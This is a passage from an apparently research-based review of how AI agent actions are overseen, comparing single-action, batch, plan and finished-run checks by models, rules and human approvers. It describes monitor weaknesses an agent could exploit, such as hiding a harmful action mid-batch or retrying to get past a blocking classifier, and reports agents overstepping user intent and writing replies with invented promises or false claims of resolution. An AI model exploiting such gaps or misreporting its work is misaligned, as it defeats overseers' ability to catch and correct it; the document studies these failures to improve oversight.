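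The simplest remedy is to let the agent run its lookups first and then check each database change with the results in view. The overseer's instructions in *The Verifier Tax* (2026) come close to this. The overseer reviews one customer-service action at a time. It must approve customer searches, which the agent needs to identify the customer, and reject database changes until the agent has confirmed the customer's identity. This is reasonable if lookups are harmless, but a lookup can do harm by exposing private records.

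Some actions can run before the overseer judges them. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) compares an overseer that reads only a coding agent's proposed action with one that also reads what the action returned. Developers can let the action run first when the agent works in a disposable copy of the code. The refund desk can't do the same with a payment, because it has no disposable copy of the customer's bank account.

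### Reading the whole batch but judging each action

The overseer can also read a batch of eight actions and give a separate verdict on each, so the unit of judgment is still one action. Han and colleagues worked out what would happen if the agent carried out every action before the first rejected one and then made a new plan.

With Llama as overseer, the agent would carry out 52% of the actions in sound eight-action retail batches, but only 6.5% if any rejection blocked the whole batch. Checking would take 414 tokens per completed action in the first case and 3,362 in the second, compared with 942 when actions are checked one at a time.

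Checking actions in batches looks like a good compromise, although the safety figures make it look safer than it is. The faulty action got through in only 1.5% of eight-action batches, compared with 18.5% when Llama judged it alone. But Llama often rejected something earlier in the batch, so the agent never reached the faulty action. The agent could propose the same action again in its next plan, but the researchers did not run that step.

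### Mistakes in the middle and mistakes that span actions

The main test made long batches look better than they are, because overseers catch mistakes more often at the end of a batch. In eight-action retail batches, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model caught every mistake in the last position but only 24% of those in the fourth. Between the same two positions, the catch rate fell from 100% to 70% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 97% to 88% for Llama. When Han and colleagues averaged over the positions tested, none of these three models had a J above 0.10 for batches of five or eight.

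An agent that knew this could hide a harmful action in the middle of a long batch. The study's planted mistakes were not adapted to the overseer in this way, so they provide little evidence of how well any batch size withstands deliberate manipulation.

The best argument for batches is that some faults lie in a combination of actions. At the refund desk, an agent might split an improper payment into two small ones. Han and colleagues built 100 faulty plans with two linked errors to test whether longer batches help. But in every plan the second error was harmful on its own, and Llama caught all of them at every batch length. The test therefore could not show whether a longer batch helps when each action looks fine alone.

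Even then, the overseer may not need to judge a larger unit. If it judges the second payment alone but can read the record of the first, it has enough information to notice the split. But it can't stop the first payment, whereas an overseer that judged both together could.

### How far to trust the retail figures

The retail false-alarm rates come from only 31 sound plans, because the study needed a database change with at least seven actions before it, and only 31 of the 114 retail tasks had one. Opus's 3.2% false-alarm rate for single actions reflects a single rejection. Llama's rate was 41.9% for single actions (95% interval 26% to 59%) and 19.4% for two actions (9% to 36%). Short batches also did better on the app tasks, which supplied 200 sound plans, so the general decline is well supported.

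Whether checking two actions at a time is better than checking one is much less clear. Llama did better with two because it raised many false alarms on single actions, but adding meaningless text to the prompt cut that false alarm rate from 41.9% to 22.6%, for reasons the researchers could not explain. When Llama gave a separate verdict on each action instead of a single verdict on the batch, it did best with one action at a time.

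False alarms were also less common on plans an agent had written itself. On correct plans from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Llama's false-alarm rate was 9.2% for one action and 27.7% for eight. But these plans consisted largely of lookups, and only about 0.5% of the eight-action ones ended in a database change. The lower rates are therefore weak evidence of how Llama would treat batches of payments or exchanges.

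In 99 cases of natural mistakes, where the agent's own plan had gone wrong, the catch rate was 7.1 percentage points higher when the model checked three actions together than when it checked one (95% interval −1.0 to 15.2). This fits the rise in catch rates on planted errors, but it can't show which length is better without matching false-alarm rates.

### What each check costs

The number of tokens needed to check one action is

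*F* / *L* + *i*

where *F* is the fixed overhead of a call to the overseer, *L* is the number of actions in the batch and *i* is the extra cost of each action. With *F* at about 655 tokens and *i* at about 135, the costs are:

| Actions per verdict | Calculation | Tokens per action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 655 + 135 | 790 |
| 2 | 655/2 + 135 | 463 |
| 8 | 655/8 + 135 | 217 |

Most of the saving comes from checking two actions at a time instead of one, which saves about 328 tokens per action. Increasing the batch from two actions to eight saves another 246 tokens per action, but for Llama in retail it also lowers J from 0.602 to 0.035.

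The formula underestimates the tokens needed to check single actions in a long run. Han and colleagues estimated *F* from tasks with no earlier history, but the prompts in their main test typically had 3,300 to 4,900 tokens because they included the record so far. If the overhead were 4,000 tokens, checking actions one at a time would take 4,135 tokens per action, and checking them in batches of eight would take 635.

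It also leaves out the tokens wasted on false alarms. The researchers projected how many tokens an agent would need to finish a retail task of eight correct actions if any rejection made it start again. With Llama's error rates, it would need about 18,200 tokens when actions were checked singly, 5,200 in pairs and 26,900 in a batch of eight. With the lower false-alarm rates on the agent's own plans, the figures were 7,600, 5,400 and 2,400, so the batch of eight used the fewest tokens. A team needs to know its own false-alarm rates before it can tell which batch size saves money.

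### Reviewing the run after it ends

Once a run is over, the overseer can use its results to judge it. In Mohammadi's refund-desk tests, the 14-billion-parameter model checked each step and caught every fault that left the reply unchanged. Given only the request and reply, it flagged many of the runs with these faults but could not tell them from sound ones.

Those flags were also unstable. After an update to the software that ran the model, the catch rates on the four types of fault behind these runs fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, although the prompt and the model's weights were the same. J was zero both times, so the overseer had never been able to detect these faults, but a team that tracked only the catch rate would have thought it had become much worse.

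Mohammadi tested every combination of view and instructions to separate their effects. In the table, J compares each faulty run with the sound run it came from.

| What the overseer read | Its task | False alarms | J when the reply was unchanged | J when the fault changed the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 22.7% | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | 15.6% | −0.01 | 0.49 |
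| Every step | Judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Every step | Check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The overseer had to see the steps to catch faults that left the reply unchanged. What it was told to judge mattered less, and only for some of these faults. When it saw every step but was told to judge the reply, it still flagged all 100 refunds that the agent had issued without an eligibility check or for the wrong amount. It flagged 32 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the policy for an invented product, and only 6 of the 50 in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy. The overseer therefore caught the refund errors under either instruction, but often missed lesser breaches of procedure when told to judge the reply.

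The 8-billion-parameter model flagged nearly every run, whether sound or faulty, but it named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged. A test that scored only how well it located faults would not have shown how often it flagged sound runs. Its verdicts averaged 57 tokens, compared with 391 for the larger model.

The larger model used only about 1,400 tokens per run to read the full record, compared with about 710 to read just the request and reply. For a run of six actions, the full record took around 230 tokens per action, about as many as approving actions in batches of eight, but the model had all the results available.

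### The reply needs its own check

Even with every step in view, the overseer was poor at checking the agent's reply. In 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure but added one of four invented promises to its reply. The overseer flagged all eight runs in which the agent offered a voucher as an apology, but only one of the other 42.

In one run, the reply said that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, although nothing in the record mentioned one. The overseer went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure and reported 92% confidence. In most of its misses, the overseer's explanation discussed the reply, and in at least 11 it mentioned the invented promise and accepted it. So the overseer often read the sentence without comparing it with the evidence.

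The overseer detected invented promises best when it saw every step and was asked to judge the reply, with a J of 0.26. Checking each step gave 0.18, but the difference could be due to chance. A separate check that splits the reply into claims and compares each with the record might do better, though Mohammadi did not test one.

For other faults, the desk may not need a model. Eight simple rules, such as requiring an eligibility check before any refund, caught every fault in four of the six types with no false alarms. They missed the invented promises and the repeated lookups. A ninth rule, which required the exact order of steps, caught the repeated lookups but also flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that the other rules had passed. Rules suit requirements the desk can state exactly, but a rule that copies one correct procedure will reject many acceptable variations.

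### Mistakes that agents make on their own

The perfect score on planted faults did not hold for natural ones. Mohammadi also had the 14-billion-parameter model handle 60 refund requests itself. The rules and a check of the outcome found faults in 13 of these runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. Checking each step caught 6 of the 13 and flagged 4 of the other 47 runs, for a J of 0.38. Judging only the request and reply caught 11 but flagged 18 of the others, for a J of 0.46.

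These numbers are too small to rank the two methods, and the same model was both agent and overseer. Even so, the large advantage of reading the steps had disappeared. In all seven runs that the step-by-step check missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and wrote a reply that read as if the problem had been resolved. The planted early stops ended with an obvious holding message, and the overseer caught 44 of the 50.

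Larger tests also show modest accuracy on natural mistakes. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a check of finished retail runs rejected 83 of 137 faulty runs and 16 of 92 correct ones (J = 0.43). On airline tasks, it rejected 25 of 41 faulty runs and 7 of 17 correct ones (J = 0.20), though 17 correct runs are too few for a precise figure.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of fault. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested models on 292 finished runs by web agents. They detected needlessly repeated actions well, with F1 scores of 84% to 90%. Language models that wrote out their judgments scored only 27% to 34% on unintended side effects. There were just 19 cases of side effects, and rarity tends to lower F1. But one small model also did badly on them by a measure that is unaffected by rarity, scoring 0.617 for side effects and 0.930 for repetition, where 0.5 is chance. This is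 worrying for anyone who relies on reviewing finished runs, because side effects are often the most important harm to find.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on natural mistakes. Experts labelled 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong, in 1,000 runs covering web research, tool use and customer service. After a mistake, later steps that depended on it also counted as wrong until the agent corrected it. Two experts labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of steps.

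The models under test read each complete run and labelled it one step at a time. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly. It identified the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in 65.8% of runs. Llama-3.3-70B, the main overseer in the batch study, scored 54.4% and 42.1% on the same two measures. Its step accuracy was lower than the roughly 63% a model would have scored by calling every step correct, an estimate based on the published shares of each label.

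Both the best commercial model and the best open one tended to call wrong and neutral steps correct, whereas the overseers in the batch study rejected too many sound plans. One possible reason is that a finished run contains the results, and many of the earlier rejections happened because those results were missing. Another is that an agent's own mistakes look more plausible than planted ones. In either case, a threshold chosen for planned actions may not suit finished runs.

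Longer runs were also harder to review, even with all the results visible. On the longest quarter of runs, accuracy on steps fell by 4 to 13 percentage points and accuracy on the first mistake by 11 to 22. Some of this decline may come from harder tasks, because Fan and colleagues did not vary the length while keeping the mistake the same.

Step labels can also reveal faults in runs that succeed. In customer-service runs, 8.0% of the steps were wrong when the run succeeded and 48.0% when it failed. Fan and colleagues also had five models choose the best of eight attempts at research questions. All five chose better with step labels and a verdict on the outcome than with the verdict alone, by 1.9 to 15.0 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with a test of 53 questions, which would make the smallest gains a single question. The same model produced both the step labels and the outcome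 verdict, so the gain required no second overseer.

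## Asking people for approval: single actions, plans or finished changes

A model can check an agent's hundredth action as carefully as its first, but people get tired. Most of the evidence about human reviewers comes from coding agents, which can ask for approval before running a command, after writing a plan or after finishing a change to the code.

### What the person sees

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to speed up the refund desk's order database. The agent decides to delete old test orders, but the script it writes would also delete some real ones.

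| What the person approves | What the screen shows | What the person can't see |
|---|---|---|
| One command | `python3 clean_orders.py` | Which orders the script deletes |
| A plan | "Delete old test orders, then add an index" | How the agent will tell test orders from real ones |
| A finished change | Every line the agent added or removed, including the script | Whether the agent has already run the script |

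Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes how developers approve single actions and plans in Claude Code, its coding agent. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, it explores the code and writes a plan, and it normally can't edit anything until the developer approves. The developer can rewrite the plan, send it back with comments or accept it. When accepting it, they also choose whether to review the edits by hand or leave later checks to a model. A finished change usually arrives as a pull request, where a reviewer can comment on particular lines, ask for changes or approve.

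*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval prompts, finds that plans and file comparisons give people the most information, but that most prompts in real products show only a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned the prompts off, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Some reports involved both.

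### People approve nearly every command

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that a classifier model that allows or blocks individual actions would replace most of Claude Code's permission prompts by default. As evidence for the change, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans.

If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Testing whether they notice dangerous commands requires planting some among the commands they review.

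Anthropic tested whether people stop dangerous commands when asked for permission, using 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while a classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89% to 89.6%.

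About 17% of people who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because there are so many. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who click quickly may also get through more prompts. Fatigue also can't fully explain why people approved dangerous commands, because about five in six did so even early in a session.

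The testers had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, because they were not working on their own projects. Developers might take more care with their own code, or they might take less because nobody is evaluating them. Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

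The 39% rejection rate for plans is much weaker evidence. A developer may reject a plan because it uses the wrong library or does more than necessary, without seeing any danger in it. Plans also appear less often than commands and include more explanation. A fair comparison would put the same dangerous step into a plan, a command approval prompt and a finished change, and include sound versions of all three.

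### One click that approves many actions

Many prompts offer to allow every later action of the same kind. A person who accepts sees one command but approves an unlimited number. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Anthropic found that 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking. Many of these rules allow, for example, any Python script, which can do almost anything.

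Narrower standing permissions reduce the risk. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a tool that confines each standing permission to a boundary, such as a single project folder. Participants granted standing permissions 3.5 times as often with this tool as with ordinary prompts. Learning permissions from a person's past approvals is riskier. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

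### The false-alarm rates

Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for the testers. If the testers rejected about 3% of safe commands, the same rate at which ordinary users reject prompts, their J would be about 0.11 overall and 0.02 after 50 prompts. These figures are rough because they combine data from two different groups of people.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, reports both kinds of error for the classifier, which works in two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about the actions that the first flagged and can allow them.

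| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real cases of overstepping | Misses on 1,000 invented data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In the 52 real cases, the agent had tried to do something harmful that went beyond what the user wanted. On these cases, J is 0.85 for the first stage alone and 0.83 for both. J doesn't show the benefit of the second stage because it counts both kinds of error equally, while dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 oversteps, only about 1% of the first stage's blocks would be correct, compared with about 17% for both stages together.

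The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on so few cases, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. It is also a reason not to generalize from the 89% catch rate, since the testers' commands were clearly dangerous, while real overstepping often looks like reasonable problem-solving. Anthropic says that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully.

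### How the classifier decides

The classifier judges one tool call at a time. It doesn't check file reads, most edits inside the project folder, or actions that match narrow rules set by the user. It does check shell commands, web requests and most other actions. Several commands joined into one line count as a single action, so the agent can't hide a harmful command behind a harmless one.

When the classifier judges an action, it also reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's earlier tool calls, except simple lookups. If the agent writes `clean_orders.py` and then runs it, the classifier can read the script, whereas the developer's approval prompt may show only the file name.

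Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input because they could sway it toward a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because a web page or file could contain instructions meant to manipulate the classifier. In tests, the classifier was worse at catching the agent overstepping when it was also given the explanations and results. It missed the fewest cases when given only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

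The restricted view leaves out information the classifier sometimes needs. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or invented it. Anthropic has since added back some facts, such as whether there is unsaved work that a command could discard. After the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got past the classifier, Anthropic gave it more information about the environment, and the classifier's miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

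In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval, and the classifier switches on again once they approve the action. Retries give a persistent agent more chances to get past the classifier. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time. The person who takes over after repeated blocks may also approve the action, although they may pay more attention than they would to a routine prompt.

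### Plans and step confirmations

Experiments outside Anthropic suggest that people are poor at spotting flawed plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The agent used GPT-3.5, now an old model. Some participants could edit its plan, some confirmed or corrected each step, some did both and some did neither.

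Three of the agent's six plans were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result. The published averages imply that, among participants who couldn't edit the plans, about 13% distrusted the flawed plans and about 13% distrusted the sound ones, so J was about zero. The flawed plans were for the riskier tasks, which should have made people more wary. However, the difference in tasks makes the comparison less reliable, and saying that you trust a plan is not the same as approving it.

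| | Agent carries out steps alone | Person confirms each step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own plan | 54% correct | 53% correct |
| Person can edit the plan | 47% correct | 56% correct |

The overall differences were not significant, but letting people edit the plan helped on some tasks and hurt on others. In one task, the user wanted two currency trades and the plan put both into a single step, although the agent could perform only one action per step. The task always failed when nobody could edit the plan, and succeeded in only 10% to 13% of runs when people could. Editing also made some good plans worse. For setting an alarm, the success rate fell from 89–95% to 75–82%.

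Confirming steps helped most when the error appeared only while the agent was carrying out the plan. In a trip-planning task, the plan was sound but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. When the agent used its own plan, step confirmation raised success from 6% to 23%, but most people still missed the error. Helping with the plan and confirming steps each made the work more demanding. Participants who did both took longer, so the researchers paid them for 40 minutes instead of the planned 30.

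Microsoft's web agent Magentic-UI also lets people edit a plan, but it asks for approval only when an action seems hard to reverse. In *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), 12 people used it to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare aquarium prices. Participants often edited plans to add their own preferences, which suggests that many of the plan rejections in Claude Code may also reflect personal preferences. Half of the participants thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while several wanted to approve payments. In a separate test, the system's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 51.9% when a model with hints about the tasks played the user, so the result is weak evidence about people.

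*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and the agent together got 16 of 31 completed attempts at the same three tasks wrong, including ten of the 12 aquarium comparisons. In six of those, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three of the participants noticed. Approving the plan could not have prevented this, because the agent made the guess later.

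They then tested whether a better display would help people check finished runs. Another 12 people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. For four answers they saw the usual log of steps, and for the other four they also saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| | Usual log | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
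| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The last counts of right and wrong answers are calculated from the published averages. People using the new display caught no additional wrong answers, and they felt surer of the ones they wrongly accepted. In an earlier test of three other displays, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. They recognized only 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the process, compared with 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions, though the displays covered different tasks. Someone approving a plan could make the same mistake, because an agent can carry out a sensible plan badly.

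### Reviewing finished changes

A finished change contains the evidence that a plan lacks, but reviewers need time to read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI, using data on 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
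| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment.

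AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. The thinner review therefore seems to come from the volume of work, not from reviewers ignoring code written by AI. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure misses faults that nobody has noticed.

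Reviewers may also become more lenient as they get used to agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. Approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell over the period. This looks like habituation, but reviewers might also have learned which tasks agents do well. The study could not distinguish these explanations because it did not plant faults in the changes and test whether reviewers caught them.

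An average review rate can hide much lower rates among some contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that in open-source AI projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and that the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so it seems to come from a small number of prolific contributors. Among the heaviest users of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

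Larger changes add to reviewers' workload. At the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, each reviewer had twice as many changes to review, and the median change was 1.7 times as long. If the median is a fair guide, each reviewer had about 3.5 times as many lines to read. After the company set its target, AI-written changes had a median of 66 lines, compared with 41 for other changes. Splitting up large changes would give reviewers less to read at once, but could separate lines that are faulty only in combination. None of these studies put the same fault into small and large changes, so they can't show at what size reviewers start to miss more faults.

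## Deciding how often to check and where to look closely

An overseer who doesn't have time to study everything can check at intervals, or skim most of the work and study a few parts closely. The unit of judgment can then change within a single piece of work.

### The best fixed interval

Suppose an overseer checks an agent after every *k* steps. If the segment since the previous check contains an error, the agent redoes that segment. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, calculate which *k* requires the least work. They assume that the check is always right, that it takes *c* times as much work as a step however long the segment is, and that each step independently goes wrong with probability *b*.

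Checking adds *c*/*k* to the cost of each step. A segment contains an error with a probability of about *b* × *k*, so redoing faulty segments adds about *b* × *k* per step. The extra cost per step is therefore roughly

*c* / *k* + *b* × *k*

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

*k* = √(*c* / *b*)

If a check takes as much work as four steps (*c* = 4) and 1% of steps go wrong (*b* = 0.01), the best interval *k* is about 20 steps. The exact work per completed step is (1 + *c*/*k*) / (1 − *b*)ᵏ, which is lowest at *k* = 18. Checking every 20 steps takes 1.47 steps' worth of work per completed step, compared with 5.05 for checking every step and 2.84 for every 100. Any interval from 10 to 30 steps comes within 6% of the minimum, so rough estimates of *c* and *b* are good enough.

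Zhao and colleagues tested the exact formula on GPT-6 Astra, which worked through 16-step chains of arithmetic and got about 4.9% of steps wrong. A program checked the segments without error, and the researchers counted each check as equivalent to 1, 4 or 16 steps of work. Of the intervals tested, checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively, required the least total work, as the formula had predicted.

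### Where the formula stops working

The formula assumes that the agent can undo a faulty segment, so it doesn't apply to actions like payments. It also assumes that each check takes the same effort, however long the segment is. If the effort is instead proportional to the segment's length, longer segments don't reduce the total effort of checking and only increase the work that must be redone after an error, so the best interval is a single step.

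Most checks by a model use a fixed number of tokens plus some for each action checked. If these are *c*₀ and *c*₁, measured relative to the tokens the agent uses per action, the same reasoning gives an interval of √(*c*₀ / ((1 + *c*₁) × *b*)). Han and colleagues measured overheads of 655 tokens per call and 135 per action. With those figures, the formula gives an interval of about eight actions for an agent that uses 1,000 tokens per action and gets 1% of its actions wrong. At that batch length, however, their main overseer rejected nearly every sound retail plan. The formula has no term for accuracy, so it can give an interval at which the verdicts are too inaccurate to use.

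An imperfect check sometimes rejects sound work, which the agent must then redo, and these false alarms accumulate as checks become more frequent. It also misses some errors, which can then affect every later step. Suppose 5% of steps go wrong, and a check after each step catches 80% of the errors but rejects 10% of sound steps. If the agent retries until the check accepts, Zhao and colleagues' formulas imply that 17% of 16-step chains still end up wrong, compared with 56% without checks. Requiring two checks with independent errors to accept each step would reduce the 17% to 4%. When checks are imperfect, a team choosing how often to check has to weigh the harm from missed errors as well as the effort of checking and redoing work.

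### Intervals when a model searches for an answer

The checking interval also matters when a model tries several continuations of a solution and an overseer decides which to keep. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) varies the number of steps between these decisions. The shortest interval, one step, gives beam search, and the longest, the whole solution, gives best-of-N, which scores only finished solutions.

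The best interval between checks depended on the model that wrote the solutions. On competition mathematics, a strong 7-billion-parameter model did best when checked every three steps, which beat checking every step by about four percentage points at peak accuracy. A weaker model, without special training in mathematics, did best when checked every step. The best interval was also shorter for small compute budgets than for larger ones.

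Difficulty had a less consistent effect. Within one set of problems, harder ones needed more frequent checks, but on the still harder AIME exam, longer intervals between checks often did better. Chen and colleagues suggest that a broader search may help more on AIME, or that the overseer's step scores may be less reliable there.

They then used separate problems to choose the interval between checks for each difficulty level and budget. With 64 candidates, their method reached 90.1% accuracy with about half the compute of beam search, which reached 87.0%. But another search method that checked every step reached 89.2%, so the advantage over the best alternative was less than one percentage point.

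These results don't isolate the effect of checking. A longer interval also makes the model branch into alternatives less often, and most of the saving came from generating fewer of them.

Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026), in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, present a theory, GRACE, that makes the opposite prediction about budgets. A fixed compute budget can cover many solutions with a coarse check on each, or fewer solutions with finer checks. GRACE predicts that finer checks work better when the budget is large or the problem is hard.

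GRACE assumes that finer checks are always more accurate, but in the physics study stepwise monitors were, if anything, slightly less accurate. GRACE's formula also implies that harder problems need a larger budget before finer checks become worthwhile, while the accompanying text says they need a smaller one.

| Problems | Solutions per problem | Whole-solution scores | Step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
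| Easy | 4 | 88.3% | 85.7% |
| Easy | 32 | 89.7% | 87.4% |
| Hard | 4 | 41.2% | 43.8% |
| Hard | 32 | 55.4% | 63.1% |

Whole-solution scores did better on easy problems at both budgets, so these accuracies contradict Krasniqi and colleagues' conclusion that step scores do better on all problems when the budget is large. The two kinds of score also came from different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unit. The results give some support for finer checks on hard problems but very little for the claim about budgets.

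### Checking only the doubtful steps

Checking at fixed intervals treats every step as equally risky. *SWE-VERIFIER* instead uses a 4-billion-parameter model to score each action that a coding agent proposes. The agent goes ahead if the score is high; otherwise it proposes alternatives and the small model chooses among them.

In a test on 202 programming tasks, the agent solved 68.48% with no checks. When one version of the small model triggered this closer comparison on 0.47% of steps, the agent solved 72.28% at 1.02 times the cost of working without checks. When the same version compared alternatives at every step, the agent solved 67.16%.

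The developers suggest that the small model had learned to recognise bad actions but not to choose between similar ones. Its training examples came from both weak and strong models, and the developers had removed near-duplicates. In use, it had to choose at every step between alternatives that all came from the same agent and might differ only slightly. This explanation is plausible, but the developers didn't test it directly.

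The gain from selective checking is also uncertain. An agent takes about 58 steps on each of these tasks, so comparing actions at 0.47% of steps means roughly one comparison for every four tasks. The success rate without checks varied by about 3.5 points between runs. On the full set of 500 tasks, the same version raised the success rate from 75.47% to 76.93%. The cost figures exclude the small model, which still had to score every proposed action.

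An earlier test on the 500 tasks, in which the agent's own model compared the alternatives, suggests that the timing of checks matters more than their number.

| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Steps that wrap up the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |

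*Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) found that, on computer and web tasks, its overseer did slightly better when it checked every five steps than when it checked only after the agent had stopped. However, the paper ran each method only once, and the results differed by only a few tasks.

Selective checking can also reduce the computation needed to look for harmful actions. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a set of rules decided which actions a model would examine, which used 69% fewer tokens than examining every action. The catch rate fell from 81.5% to 72.8%, but the false-alarm rate also fell, from 11.8% to 5.9%, so J (the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate) dropped only from 0.70 to 0.67. The selective method missed ten unsafe runs that the full method caught, and in five of them the rules had skipped the action that showed the run was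 unsafe.

### Finding the fault in a run that failed

An overseer who already knows that a run failed can use a different search. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures by teams of agents. For each failure, experts identified the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. This took them about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure.

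GPT-4o then searched the logs in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time until it found an error, or used binary search. In binary search, the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then does the same with that half until one step remains.

The table separates short logs (up to ten steps) from long ones (up to 130 steps). The accuracies are averages over tests with and without the correct answer to the task.

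| Method | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs | Right step, short logs | Tokens per long log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 54.3% | 4.4% | 13.0% | 17,106 |
| Binary search | 44.0% | 6.9% | 20.3% | 34,659 |
| One step at a time | 33.6% | 7.9% | 20.4% | 87,720 |
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 19.1% | n/a |

Binary search takes about twice as much reading as going through the log once, because the model reads the whole log, then half of it, then a quarter, and so on. It needs only about seven choices for a 100-step log, but one wrong choice discards the half with the error. If each choice is right 80% of the time, all seven are right only 21% of the time. Choosing the right half is hard when an early mistake causes visible trouble only later. Binary search works much better when the overseer can test whether the work is still sound at the midpoint, as a programmer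 can by running an earlier version of the code.

On long logs, reading the whole log came within five steps of the error 43.1% of the time, compared with 36.2% for binary search and 33.6% for reading one step at a time. Zhang and colleagues also combined two methods by having the model read the whole log to pick the responsible agent, then go through only that agent's steps. This found the exact step where the error occurred 12.3% of the time, but used 149,177 tokens.

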